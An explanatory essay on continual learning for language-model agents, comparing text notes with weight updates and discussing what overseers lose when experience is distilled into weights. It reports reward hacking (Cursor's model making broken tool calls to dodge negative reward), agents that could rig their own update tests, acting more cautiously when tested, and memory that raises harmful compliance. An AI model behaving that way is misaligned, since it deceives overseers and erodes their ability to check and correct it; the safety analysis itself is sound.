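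Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra or anything derived from it. The model is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked difficult questions that the textbooks don't answer directly. He predicts that the model would fail.

His reason is that a transformer processes each new token through a fixed number of layers, and within that pass each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If each idea takes several layers to build, the model runs out of layers before it reaches the difficult ones. It can write notes, but its next pass starts from the bottom layer with the same weights, so the notes are as hard to follow as the textbook. A human student can follow her own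 notes because weeks of study have changed her brain.

A commenter on the post objects that writing does get around the limit. The model can write a sentence stating what its top layers worked out, and its bottom layers can process that sentence on the next pass. If the sentence explains matrices well, the KV cache can hold a useful representation of the idea, much as updated weights would. Reinforcement learning could also train a model to write explanations that suit it, and to try a different one when the first doesn't help. Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that anything the model writes only adds more text to them.

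Byrnes says nobody has run this experiment, and the commenter agrees that current models would fail it. They disagree about how long a chain of unfamiliar ideas a model can follow without a change to its weights. Most of what an employee learns in six months involves short chains. The fact about the build script, for example, needs only concepts that every coding model already has. Byrnes's argument therefore applies more to agents that invent new fields of science, the case he cares about, than to agents that work in an office.

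The post's title refers to Byrnes's related claim that showing a model many examples of people learning won't teach it to learn as they do over long periods. Suppose a developer trains a transformer on the complete record of a program that gets better at an Atari game over a million steps, then freezes the weights and has the transformer continue the record. Byrnes thinks the transformer could not keep improving as the program did, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates using only its temporary state.

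This argument is also a problem for context distillation, which needs a teacher that can already use the text in its context. A model that can't follow the textbook can't serve as that teacher. Recursive distillation might solve this. The developer would first distil the chapter on matrices, and the student would then read the chapter on eigenvectors with the material on matrices already in its weights. Another commenter suggests a loop of this kind. Byrnes leaves open whether it would work, but says that the learning would then come from the program that runs the training. The earlier experiments with repeated rounds did not test a long chain of new concepts.

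### What training would have to do

Patel thinks people learn by compressing experience, and that the compression helps them generalise. To show how much tighter the storage is in weights, he compares Llama-3-70B's cache with its training. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it stores

70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion = 0.075 bits per token

The cache uses about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights. This ratio is a poor measure of how much useful information each one holds, because the cache keeps separate keys and values at every layer, and most of the 15 trillion training tokens repeat things the model had already learned.

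Compression also takes a lot of data. Patel accepts this and gives the example of Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits as a programmer types. Cursor can keep training it on live use because it gets more than 400 million requests a day, and they all provide data on the same thing, namely which suggestions people accept. One week of work with one team provides far less data.

Patel's main remedy is on-policy context distillation, with the model at the end of a long session as the teacher. He believes that, like reinforcement learning, it changes the model only as much as the task requires. But Wang and colleagues found that when the teacher had seen a solution, this kind of distillation changed the model more than reinforcement learning did and made it forget more.

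He also suggests a more speculative remedy, which he calls dreaming. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, could beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game because it played dozens of imagined games for each real step. A language model could similarly write simulations of its workplace and practise in them. The debugging agent could build copies of the payment service with different faults, since software is easy to copy, but it would have more trouble simulating the customers.

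The claim that training generalises from a small amount of experience is the weakest part of the argument at present. In Gou and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain on software was limited to tasks in the training records. Tu distinguishes average corrections from ones that depend on the situation, which suggests that a model trained on a few weeks of work would mostly learn the average corrections.

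### When the developer replaces the model

Even if training worked well, it would tie an agent's experience to one set of weights, and developers replace their models often. Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 and has since replaced it with Composer 2.5. An adapter trained for one model doesn't generally fit another, but a new model can read the old one's notes immediately. Letta therefore regards weights as temporary and learned text as the lasting asset.

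Its long-term proposal uses both text and weight updates. The agent keeps its experience as text notes, and once a set of notes has proved reliable, the developer generates training data from it and distils it into the weights. The weights then hold a copy of the notes that is faster to use. When a new model arrives, the developer repeats the distillation from the same notes. Under this plan, an agent can do without weight updates, so the developer has to decide when they are worth the money.

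### The price of reading notes

Suppose an agent has 20,000 tokens of notes and does 1,000 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both cost $2 per million input tokens, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #188*, so one reading of the notes costs 4 cents. The other figures here are assumptions:

- With caching, the provider keeps the KV cache for the notes and charges a tenth of the normal price to use it again.
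- The agent either reads the notes once per task or has them in context for all 50 steps of a task, with a separate charge for each step.
- A training run costs $200. Tests of the old and new models cost $500, for 500 tasks each at 50 cents a task. Four hours of an engineer's time cost $400.

| | Notes read once per task | Notes in context for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | $40 | $2,000 |
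| Cache lasts for one task | $40 | $236 |
| Cache lasts for all the tasks | $4 | $200 |
| Training and checks | $1,100 | $1,100 |

Training is cheaper only for the long tasks without caching, where it pays for itself after 550 tasks. With a cache that lasts for one task, breaking even takes about 4,700 long tasks. If the notes change every week, the developer has to pay for training and checks again each time. Free training wouldn't change the total much, because the checks cost $900 of the $1,100.

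Small differences in quality can matter more than any of these amounts. If fixing a failed task costs $5, a student that fails one more task in a hundred than the model with notes adds $50 over 1,000 tasks, which is more than the cost of reading the notes once per task without caching. However, the table also leaves out two benefits of using the student, which saves time by reading less and has more room in its context.

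Weight updates become more attractive when many users need the same lesson. At these prices, even cached notes would cost $1.6 million a day for 400 million daily requests, while a single training run could serve all of them.

### What companies do

What companies do in practice roughly reflects these costs. General assistants keep what they learn about each user as text. Claude, for example, stores information from past chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed, according to the publication Transformer. So far, the products that update a model's weights from live use have been narrow ones with many users, and Cursor is the clearest example.

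Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its Tab model and collect the data for the next training step. A version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor does something similar for its coding agent, Composer, which is a much larger model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters.

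Cursor's reason for using live data supports Patel. Cursor says it can simulate the computer Composer works on, but the person directing Composer is much harder to simulate, and using real users avoids the errors that a simulated user would introduce. The measured gains for Composer 1.5 were modest. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real time RL* lists a 2.28% increase in how often the agent's edits survived, a 3.13% drop in dissatisfied follow-up messages and a 10.3% drop in delay.

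The model also learned some bad habits from its users' reactions. It learned to make broken tool calls, which could prevent a negative reward, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. A text memory can store bad lessons too, but a faulty weight update to a shared model affects every user at once.

All of this differs from what Patel wants. Cursor's updates train one shared model on what works for users in general. Its customers still rely on text to give the debugging agent knowledge of the payment service, because the updates don't cover it.

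### The predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Transformer collected several forecasts about continual learning. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a few months earlier that the problem might be easier than it looked. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought solving it would take three to five more big papers. Patel had expected it to remain a bottleneck for several years.

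By late October, Douglas's prediction had not obviously come true. No major developer appears to have announced a general assistant that learns each user's job in its weights. In June, Patel still described such learning as the next breakthrough. He now imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up, and have what it learned distilled into the base model. But Douglas didn't define what would count as a satisfying solution, and Cursor's updates, some of which predate his forecast, might qualify under a looser reading.

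Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google published on 27 October and calls sleep. While the model is in use, it holds new information in fast, short-term memory. It then stops taking input and goes through two stages. In the first, it activates unused low-rank parts of the network, distils the short-term memory into them, and clears that memory. In the second, it generates practice examples that mix different subjects, filters them, and trains on the ones it keeps.

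This method resembles context distillation on a schedule, with new parameters set aside to protect the old ones. When the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages in turn, it lost almost nothing on the earlier ones, while models using ordinary fine-tuning or in-context learning forgot them. It also learned facts from documents better than a fine-tuned model did. The mathematics tests used a model with 8 billion parameters. Search Engine Journal still described Google's products as having a fixed knowledge cutoff.

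The forecasts that treated weight updates as optional did better. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI had written that larger systems would appear to learn like people without any special method. Mowshowitz had argued that models could transform the economy without continual learning. In *AI #188* he reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has made him considerably more productive. That is one user's impression. It shows that models kept getting more useful while their weights stayed frozen between releases, but not that such a model can match an employee with six months in the job.

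Some people expect models' capabilities to jump suddenly once weight updates work, and call the unused potential a "continual learning overhang". If models could reliably move what they learn in context into their weights, every deployed copy could add to the skills that all copies share. The size of the jump would depend on how well training generalises from a little experience, and the results so far suggest that progress would be slower at first.

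Researchers also disagree about how much remains to be solved. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that forgetting is only part of the problem. Existing methods still depend on people to prepare the data and choose which parts of the model to change. In his view, an agent that learned as people do would have to collect training data from its own experience and work out for itself what problem it was facing.

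## What an agent would need to run the update itself

An agent that collected its own training data would still depend on someone to train on it and to decide whether the new model should replace the old one. There are three ways to divide these jobs:

- In a developer-run update, developers distil the agent's experience. OEL works like this: the model writes the lessons, but the developers run the training and deploy the result.
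- In an agent-proposed update, the agent writes or chooses the training data, and a fixed pipeline trains on it.
- In a self-run update, the agent chooses the data, starts the training and decides whether to keep the result.

Researchers have demonstrated updates that developers run and updates that agents propose. In some experiments, models have written changes to their own weights, but no published experiment appears to show an agent running the complete update itself.

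### A model that writes its own training text

SEAL, the method of Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, is an agent-proposed update. The model writes the text it will train on, and reinforcement learning rewards text that leads to better updates:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit.
2. A fixed program trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the self-edit.
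3. The model, with the adapter attached, answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program records the score, discards the adapter and tries other self-edits for the same passage.
5. The model trains to write self-edits like the one that scored highest.

The model writes training text with the passage in context and later answers without the passage, as in context distillation. But the adapter trains only on that text, without teacher probabilities. Step 5 uses the simple reinforcement learning update from the section on task records. The best self-edit gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the update amounts to fine-tuning on the best self-edits. The program discards what the model learned about each passage, so only the model's skill at writing training text accumulates.

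Each round used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three training runs per self-edit. These 750 short runs took about six hours on two GPUs. After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered these percentages of SQuAD questions correctly:

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
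| Passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edits, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

People chose the wording of the instruction, and that wording mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. When told to rewrite a passage in several ways instead of listing its implications, the model reached 49.4% accuracy on single passages before reinforcement learning and 55.6% after it.

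In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose training settings for visual puzzles, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. After reinforcement learning, its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before. But the researchers tested only eight puzzles, which they had selected from those the model could solve with the right settings.

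SEAL did not prevent forgetting. When the researchers kept the changes and trained on up to eight passages in turn, scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. The reward did not discourage this, because it depended only on questions about the current passage.

The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while it still has the passage in context. An agent seldom has known answers for its own work, so it might have to do the same, and it would then be tested on questions it wrote.

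In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) left more of the choices to the model. Qwen3-8B wrote its own instructions for producing the training text and picked the main training settings. Its best accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written instruction. It achieved this with a list of earlier instructions and their scores, which began with four written by people. Without the list, it never scored above 28.7%. The list also helped it recover after it initially chose a learning rate so high that accuracy fell to 4.4%.

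### Changing the weights without training

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, come closer to a self-run update. In their system, SELFWRITE, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model attempts mathematics problems, inspects its own weights and writes a program that changes them. In a typical edit, the program averages a layer's output on problems the model got wrong, subtracts the average for problems it got right, and scales the difference to a direction d of length one. It then weakens that direction in a table of weights W:

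W_new = W − α d(dᵀW)

With α = 1, the table can no longer produce any output along d. The hope is that d carries something that leads to wrong answers.

Eight separate sessions each produce one edit. A fixed program tests all eight on the same 500 problems, with four attempts at each, and merges the best edit if it beats the current model. The edited model then writes the next set of edits. After five generations, accuracy on 500 other problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a larger gain of 6.6 percentage points for another 27-billion-parameter model that edited itself without training.

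Neither method is context distillation, because neither trains a student to match a teacher. SELFWRITE is also not a fully self-run update, because the model writes the edit but does not control whether it is kept.

### What a deployed agent lacks

A self-run update has four requirements. The last column is a judgement about common arrangements, and there are exceptions:

| Requirement | What would meet it | What a deployed agent ordinarily has |
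|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | The files of an open model, or a fine-tuning service | Use of a model whose weights it can't read or change |
| Computing power | GPUs, or credit with a service | A machine for running code, and a budget that someone else sets |
| A test of the update | Tasks kept out of training, with reliable scoring | Its own logs, and sometimes software tests |
| A way to replace itself | Permission to change which model its software calls | No such permission |

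A fine-tuning service can easily meet the first two requirements. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 406* uses a short script and an access key to run a small version of the language-labelling recipe described earlier, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 12 sentences. A coding agent with a key and permission to spend money could run such a script. But an agent running on a closed model that the service didn't offer would be training a different model from its own.

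Training one adapter takes little compute compared with finding a good update. SELFWRITE ran on eight GPUs, and testing the eight edits in each generation took 16,000 answers of up to 16,384 tokens each.

After a successful training run, the agent's software would still call the old model until someone changed a setting. An agent that runs an open model on a server it administers could change the setting itself, and might have everything it needs to run the update except a good test.

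### Testing experience before training on it

A test that an update must pass is often called a gate. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide which experience to distil. The paper's agent runs on GPT-5.6 Terra. It writes a prompt for a separate image generator, checks the picture against the request and revises the prompt, making up to five attempts. Over many tasks, the agent builds a library of at most five skills for improving a request before the first attempt.

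The researchers then distilled the agent's prompts into the image generator. The generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in several steps, predicting at each step how the picture should change. The student sees only the user's request q, while the teacher also sees the agent's final prompt p. Both make a prediction for the student's own unfinished picture xₖ, and training reduces the squared difference between them, averaged over the steps:

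L(θ) = average over k of ‖ v_θ(xₖ, q) − v_teacher(xₖ, q, p) ‖²

These are average scores on four tests, out of 100:

| What the generator had to help it | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| The agent without skills | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| The agent with skills | 81.8 | 84.2 |

The generator on its own gained about a fifth of what the agent and its skills had added. Much of the rest probably comes from checking pictures and trying again, which a prompt can't convey. The prompts had to match the request, since training with prompts from other tasks raised the score only to 61.1. After distillation, the agent did slightly better without its old skills than it had with them, so the researchers cleared the library and let it build a new one.

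Under the researchers' admission rule, an agent with a given skill library qualifies for distillation only if it does better on held-out tasks than the generator does alone. This rule is easy to meet, because the agent without any skills already beats the generator by about 19 points. On one of the four tests, the new skills lowered the agent's score from 73.7 to 69.5, but that version would still have qualified because the generator alone scored 46.8. In practice the researchers were stricter and distilled the library with the best held-out score.

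The rule is also applied before training, so it doesn't show whether training improved the generator. The researchers used the held-out tasks again to choose among saved versions of the trained generator, but they describe no rule for rejecting all of them. They ran only one cycle of distillation and never trained GPT-5.6 Terra, the part of the agent that reasons and writes the skills.

### Who controls the gate

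A gate matters because the training loss falls for false lessons as well as true ones. In Thinking Machines' tutorial, the teacher mislabelled a Turkish sentence and an Urdu one, and the student made the same two mistakes on new sentences. The student scored 10 out of 12 against the true labels, but would probably have scored 12 out of 12 against the teacher's labels.

In all these experiments, people chose the test, and something other than the model being updated scored the results. Zhang and Li also hid the test problems from the model, which received only each edit's score and the ID numbers of the problems that edit had fixed or broken. Even without intending to cheat, an agent that controlled the test its updates must pass could pick tasks that resemble its lessons, or keep trying updates until one passed.

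Even a hidden test can reward luck when an agent makes repeated attempts. If all eight of SELFWRITE's edits in one generation were useless, the scores of the current model and the eight edited ones would differ only by luck. Each would be equally likely to score highest, so an edited model would come first eight times out of nine. SELFWRITE accepted its third edit for a gain of 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000. Over the whole run, accuracy rose by 2.50 points on the problems used to choose edits but only 1.45 on the others, which is consistent with part of the larger gain being luck.

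An update can also pass a fair test and still do harm later. In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026) trained small models on their own corrected answers, chose the best of three updates, and then let each model update itself once more. For two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, the chosen updates changed the average score by +0.02 points at first and −1.76 points after the second update. Nearly all of the decline came from one model. A stricter gate required a gain on the trained task and no loss elsewhere. It blocked most updates, but the researchers could not show that it did better than never updating. Each update trained on only two corrected answers, so the results may not apply to larger batches.

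Whoever controls the test that an update must pass also decides what counts as an improvement. A company that fine-tunes an agent for one job may test only whether the agent does that job better, so an update could pass even if it made the agent worse at refusing dangerous requests.

### What an agent might pass on to its successor

If an agent chose its own lessons, it could also influence what its successor valued or ignored, though none of these experiments tested this.

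Suppose the debugging agent saves the lessons that helped it pass tests sooner and ignores reviewers' complaints that its fixes were hard to read. Even if every lesson it saves is true, its successor trains on passing tests quickly and not on responding to reviewers, so it may be even less likely to record their complaints. If the agent also writes the gate, it will probably measure how quickly tests pass, and each update will look like an improvement. After several rounds, the agent could give readable code much less weight, although nobody decided that it should.

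A lesson can also change the model's priorities directly. "Ask the user only when the job can't continue" might save time, but a model trained on it could stop mentioning changes that the user would have rejected. An agent could even select lessons that protect a goal its developers want to remove. Even without such a motive, an ordinary bias in what the agent notices would skew which lessons it selects.

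The closest evidence is that the instructions in Cheong and colleagues' experiment quickly became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of their wording rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the list of earlier instructions, and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. The researchers think slightly better instructions came to dominate the training data, so the model wrote more instructions like those. But the experiment concerned the format of training text, not values, and the list itself encouraged the model to stay close to earlier successes.

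The image study offers a little evidence on whether an agent can tell which experience is worth learning from. Wang and colleagues kept only the prompts that had improved the picture according to the agent's own checker. This cut the training examples from 1,558 to 940 and left the average score almost unchanged, at 65.1, although the smaller amount of data may have hidden a benefit from the selection.

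Feedback from real work would correct some biases in how the agent selects lessons. If reviewers rejected unreadable fixes, the rejections would appear in the agent's logs as failures, and an outside gate could include similar cases. The bias would be hardest to correct where neglecting a lesson causes no visible failure, such as when a user never learns about a change they would have rejected. Developers who choose the lessons have blind spots too, but training the agent doesn't change their judgement. If the agent selects its own lessons, each update may change how it selects the next ones.

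## What overseers lose when experience leaves readable text

While an agent's lessons are still text, a supervisor can read them and spot a bias, such as that none of them mentions the reviewers' complaints. After distillation, the supervisor has to infer that bias from what the agent does. This is the main safety argument for keeping experience in notes, though notes are a less reliable guide to an agent's behaviour than they seem.

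### One note and what a supervisor can do with it

Suppose the payment service has a refund test that takes 40 minutes because it calls a simulated bank. One afternoon the simulator is down, so the debugging agent leaves the test out, finishes the job and writes in its notes, "Skip the slow test." The advice was right that afternoon, but it's wrong whenever the simulator works. Correcting it is much easier in a file than in the weights:

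| Operation | On the notes file | On a weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Read what the agent learned | Open the file and find the line | Question the agent, or watch whether it runs the test |
| Trace a decision to a lesson | Rerun the job without the line | Train another student without the lesson and compare the two |
| Edit the lesson | Add "while the bank simulator is down" | Train on the corrected lesson, then check that the old habit has gone |
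| Delete the lesson | Remove the line | Train the habit away, or restore older weights and lose that night's other lessons |
| Compare versions | See one new line | See millions of slightly different numbers |
| Filter before storage | Reject the line | Filter the training data, and hope the student learns only what the data state |

Tracing shows the difference in cost. The effect of a note m on an action a in situation x is

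effect = p(a | M, x) − p(a | M without m, x)

where M is the full set of notes. If the agent skips the test 90% of the time with the note and 15% without it, the note accounts for 75 percentage points. (The numbers are invented.) *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) looks for harmful notes in this way. The researchers froze an agent's notes partway through a series of tasks, then compared its work on later tasks with the full notes and with one entry missing, using five paired runs per entry. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates a similar effect and gives the agent only the notes that improve its answers.

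After distillation, the same comparison becomes

effect = p_θ(M)(a | x) − p_θ(M without m)(a | x)

where θ(M) is the weights after training on the lessons in M. Every lesson now needs its own training run. At the $200 per run assumed earlier, checking 200 lessons would cost $40,000. With a notes file of 20,000 tokens, 20 reruns for each lesson would cost about $160 in input tokens.

Comparing versions of a file can also reveal a trend. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) scores edits to an agent's skill files by how much they increase its tendency to seek out data. So far the method covers only that trait, on 63 public skills.

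If an agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can check what the agent retained as well as what it was shown. Subramani, Arike and colleagues make this point in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there adds that what an agent chooses to remember may be better evidence of its values than its answers are.

### The argument in premises

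The case against distilling experience runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent's notes reveal what it has learned.
2. A change to its weights does not, at least with current tools.
3. Evaluations before release describe the model that the evaluators tested, and later weight updates replace that model.
4. So moving experience from notes into weights leaves overseers knowing less about the agent.

The third premise comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). The post's example is CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months it learns techniques for exploiting software flaws from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also learns to give in when users object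 to a refusal, because it trains on user satisfaction and most users who object are legitimate. It may learn to behave more cautiously in conversations that resemble tests. The evaluators' report is then out of date, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

Chan argues in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single model that doesn't change.

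However, CodeBot learns continuously, while context distillation usually works in rounds. A developer can test each new student before deploying it, and the results hold until the next round. For most distilled agents, the third premise is therefore about the cost of testing. At the $500 per round assumed earlier, testing 180 nightly updates would cost $90,000, and those tests would check only whether the agent did its job.

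The third premise also applies to notes. An agent with six months of notes can behave very differently from the one that evaluators tested with an empty file. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post of the LessWrong series, Subramani and colleagues point out that evaluators could invent a large set of memories for testing but would struggle to reproduce the chains of events that build up over months of real use. But if the weights are frozen, removing the notes restores exactly the model that the evaluators tested.

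### How far an agent can drift

Subramani and colleagues sort updates to an agent along two scales. An update is legible if people can read what changed, and inscrutable if they can't. It is bounded if something limits how far it can take the agent from the extensively tested version, and unbounded otherwise. Keeping a short notes file while the weights stay frozen is legible and fairly bounded. Nightly training of all the weights is usually inscrutable and unbounded, the combination that most worries Subramani and colleagues.

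The Oxford post suggests a limit on how far a deployed model may move from its tested state, with a new evaluation if it goes further. The starting point matters. Suppose each night's training doubles the odds that the agent skips the slow test, as in the earlier example of a model that answered without searching. We can measure KL(new model ‖ older model) in nats:

| Night | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
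|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of skipping the test | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% | 63% |
| Distance from the previous night | – | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| Distance from the tested model | – | 0.017 | 0.101 | 0.316 | 0.708 | 1.239 |

A limit of 0.06 nats on the distance from the previous night's model would allow all five updates, although the agent ends up skipping the test most of the time. The same limit measured from the tested model would stop the second update. Even then, the average distance can stay small when the agent's handling of rare requests changes a lot.

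### Values that change in use

Before release, a developer can drop training tasks that teach bad habits, but an agent that learns on the job trains on whatever the job rewards. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. Bad habits learned this way may also affect how the agent behaves outside the job. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which they call emergent misalignment.

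An agent might also reorganise its own goals. It might come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian has done this.

The debugging agent might collect three sensible lessons: skip the slow test while the simulator is down, don't ask the user about trivial changes, and merge small fixes without waiting for a second review. All three fit a broader principle that finishing sooner matters most. If the agent wrote that principle in its notes, its supervisor could delete it. But training on the three lessons could produce the same tendency even if nobody wrote the principle down.

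Subramani and colleagues rely mostly on analogies and reasoning, and say that several researchers disagree with them about whether agents will reflect on their main goals. An agent might reconsider only its methods. A frozen model that reads the three lessons in its context could infer the broader principle too, without recording it. The first premise is therefore too strong, because notes show what the agent wrote but not everything the notes lead it to do.

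### Harm from notes that look harmless

This gap has already shown up in experiments. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents collect notes while doing harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. They then gave the agents harmful requests. The weights stayed frozen throughout, yet the agents carried out more of these requests once they had notes. These are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded for four of the seven models:

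| Model | Web, before | Web, after | Household, before | Household, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 23 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 53 | 25.3 | 28.6 |

The other three models also got worse on both tests, and all seven got worse on a third. The researchers think this happened because the notes focused on how to complete tasks and left out when to refuse. Notes about refusals reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. When the researchers replaced the notes with equally long instructions, success rates stayed close to the original level, so the extra length of the context was not the cause. The Oxford post predicts a similar weakening of refusals from weight updates, but here it came from text.

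Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured how the risk grows as notes accumulate. They built up an office assistant's memory from ordinary correspondence, pausing at regular intervals to ask it the same 40 questions. They counted a violation only if the assistant answered the same question safely without memory and the unsafe content came from its memory. In one example, a summary merged two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000.

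In the two simulated offices, violation rates rose to about 30–50% for memory systems that searched widely through old records. They often stayed at 10–20% for a system that used only recent records. The researchers had chosen questions on which at least one system had already failed, so these rates don't show how often violations happen in ordinary use.

They also tested agents on two platforms that store memory in plain text files. Each agent had a note describing a routine that could expose passwords, and the researchers surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about software work. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords more often as the harmless notes grew, and no agent pointed out the problem. The samples were small. GPT-5.4's highest rates were two cases out of 20 (10%) on one platform and six out of 20 (30%) on the other.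 Still, a supervisor who read only the dangerous note could not have predicted the increase.

Readable memory can still be unsafe. But both experiments support the claim that notes are easier to oversee than weights, which is all the argument for notes requires. The researchers could isolate the harm from memory by running the same model with and without it. In the simulated offices, software that checked the retrieved records could also flag 97–98% of violations before the assistant answered, though with many false alarms.

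Distilling the notes might not remove the harm either. With the notes in context, the teacher is more likely to carry out harmful requests, and a student that learned to match it on those requests would be too. Neither study trained a student, so it's unclear how much of this tendency would transfer if the practice tasks were all harmless.

The pace of the decline may also differ. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent with a growing memory behaved safely until round 60, then suddenly got worse. The paper reports a gradual decline when the model itself was trained. A supervisor has a better chance of tracing a sudden change to a particular event.

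### Shortcuts that reading the notes uncovered

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) gives the best example of what a person can learn by reading an agent's memory. The researchers gave web-browsing agents two established methods of keeping notes and ran each experiment three times. With notes, results varied more between runs in 17 of 24 cases. One method raised the success rate on a set of website tasks by 1.5 percentage points when the tasks came in their usual order, which starts with easier ones, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled them.

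They read the notes to find out why. The agents kept recommending APIs, which let programs exchange data directly, even though the agents could only use a browser. Other notes contained instructions to ask the user for confirmation, which the test did not allow, so an agent could wait until time ran out.

Some notes recorded a shortcut for tasks on a map website. When the site failed to load, an agent had estimated the distance between two places with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was sometimes close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the shortcut as a lesson. In later tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and used the formula again, even though it was supposed to use the site's route planner. The shortcut spread more when it entered an agent's memory earlier.

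If the researchers had distilled these lessons, the student might have estimated distances without a note explaining why. They could still have found the formula in its written reasoning, if it wrote any. But some forms of distillation train the student to answer without writing out its reasoning, and then the only evidence of the formula would be a pattern of slightly wrong distances.

The researchers also got ideas for repairs from reading the notes. They gave the scoring rules and reports of failed clicks to the model that writes the lessons, and told it to leave out APIs and requests for confirmation. These changes recovered 31% of the lost performance. The agents still did worse on shuffled tasks than agents without notes, so most of the problem remained unexplained even though the researchers could read every note.

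### Notes that leave out the important part

A note can also mislead by omission. The debugging agent might have first written "Skip the slow test while the bank simulator is down", and a later cleanup of the file might have removed the condition.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that models often lose such conditions when they rewrite their notes. They had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles, all of which it could already solve without notes, and update the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but its other figures put failures at 46–47%.) When the model wrote lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. In ten repeated runs with a wider set of 33 puzzles, average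 accuracy on a single attempt fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% with them.

Keeping the raw records helps. Agents that could choose what to store mostly kept the original records, and they were twice as accurate as agents forced to turn everything into lessons. But raw records are far too long for a supervisor to read in full. Six months at a million tokens a day is about 100 million words, which would take more than three years of full-time reading at 250 words a minute. A practical compromise is to link each lesson to the part of the log it came from, so that the supervisor can check a suspicious line against the original event and see that the simulator was down.

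This objection is a stronger argument against summaries than for storing lessons in weights. Distillation often starts from the same lessons, so a student model can learn to skip the test without learning the missing condition.

### Notes that the agent ignores

Even a complete note may not explain what an agent does. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' notes and measured the effect on performance. The agents usually did worse when the full records of past tasks were altered, but altering short lessons often made little difference.

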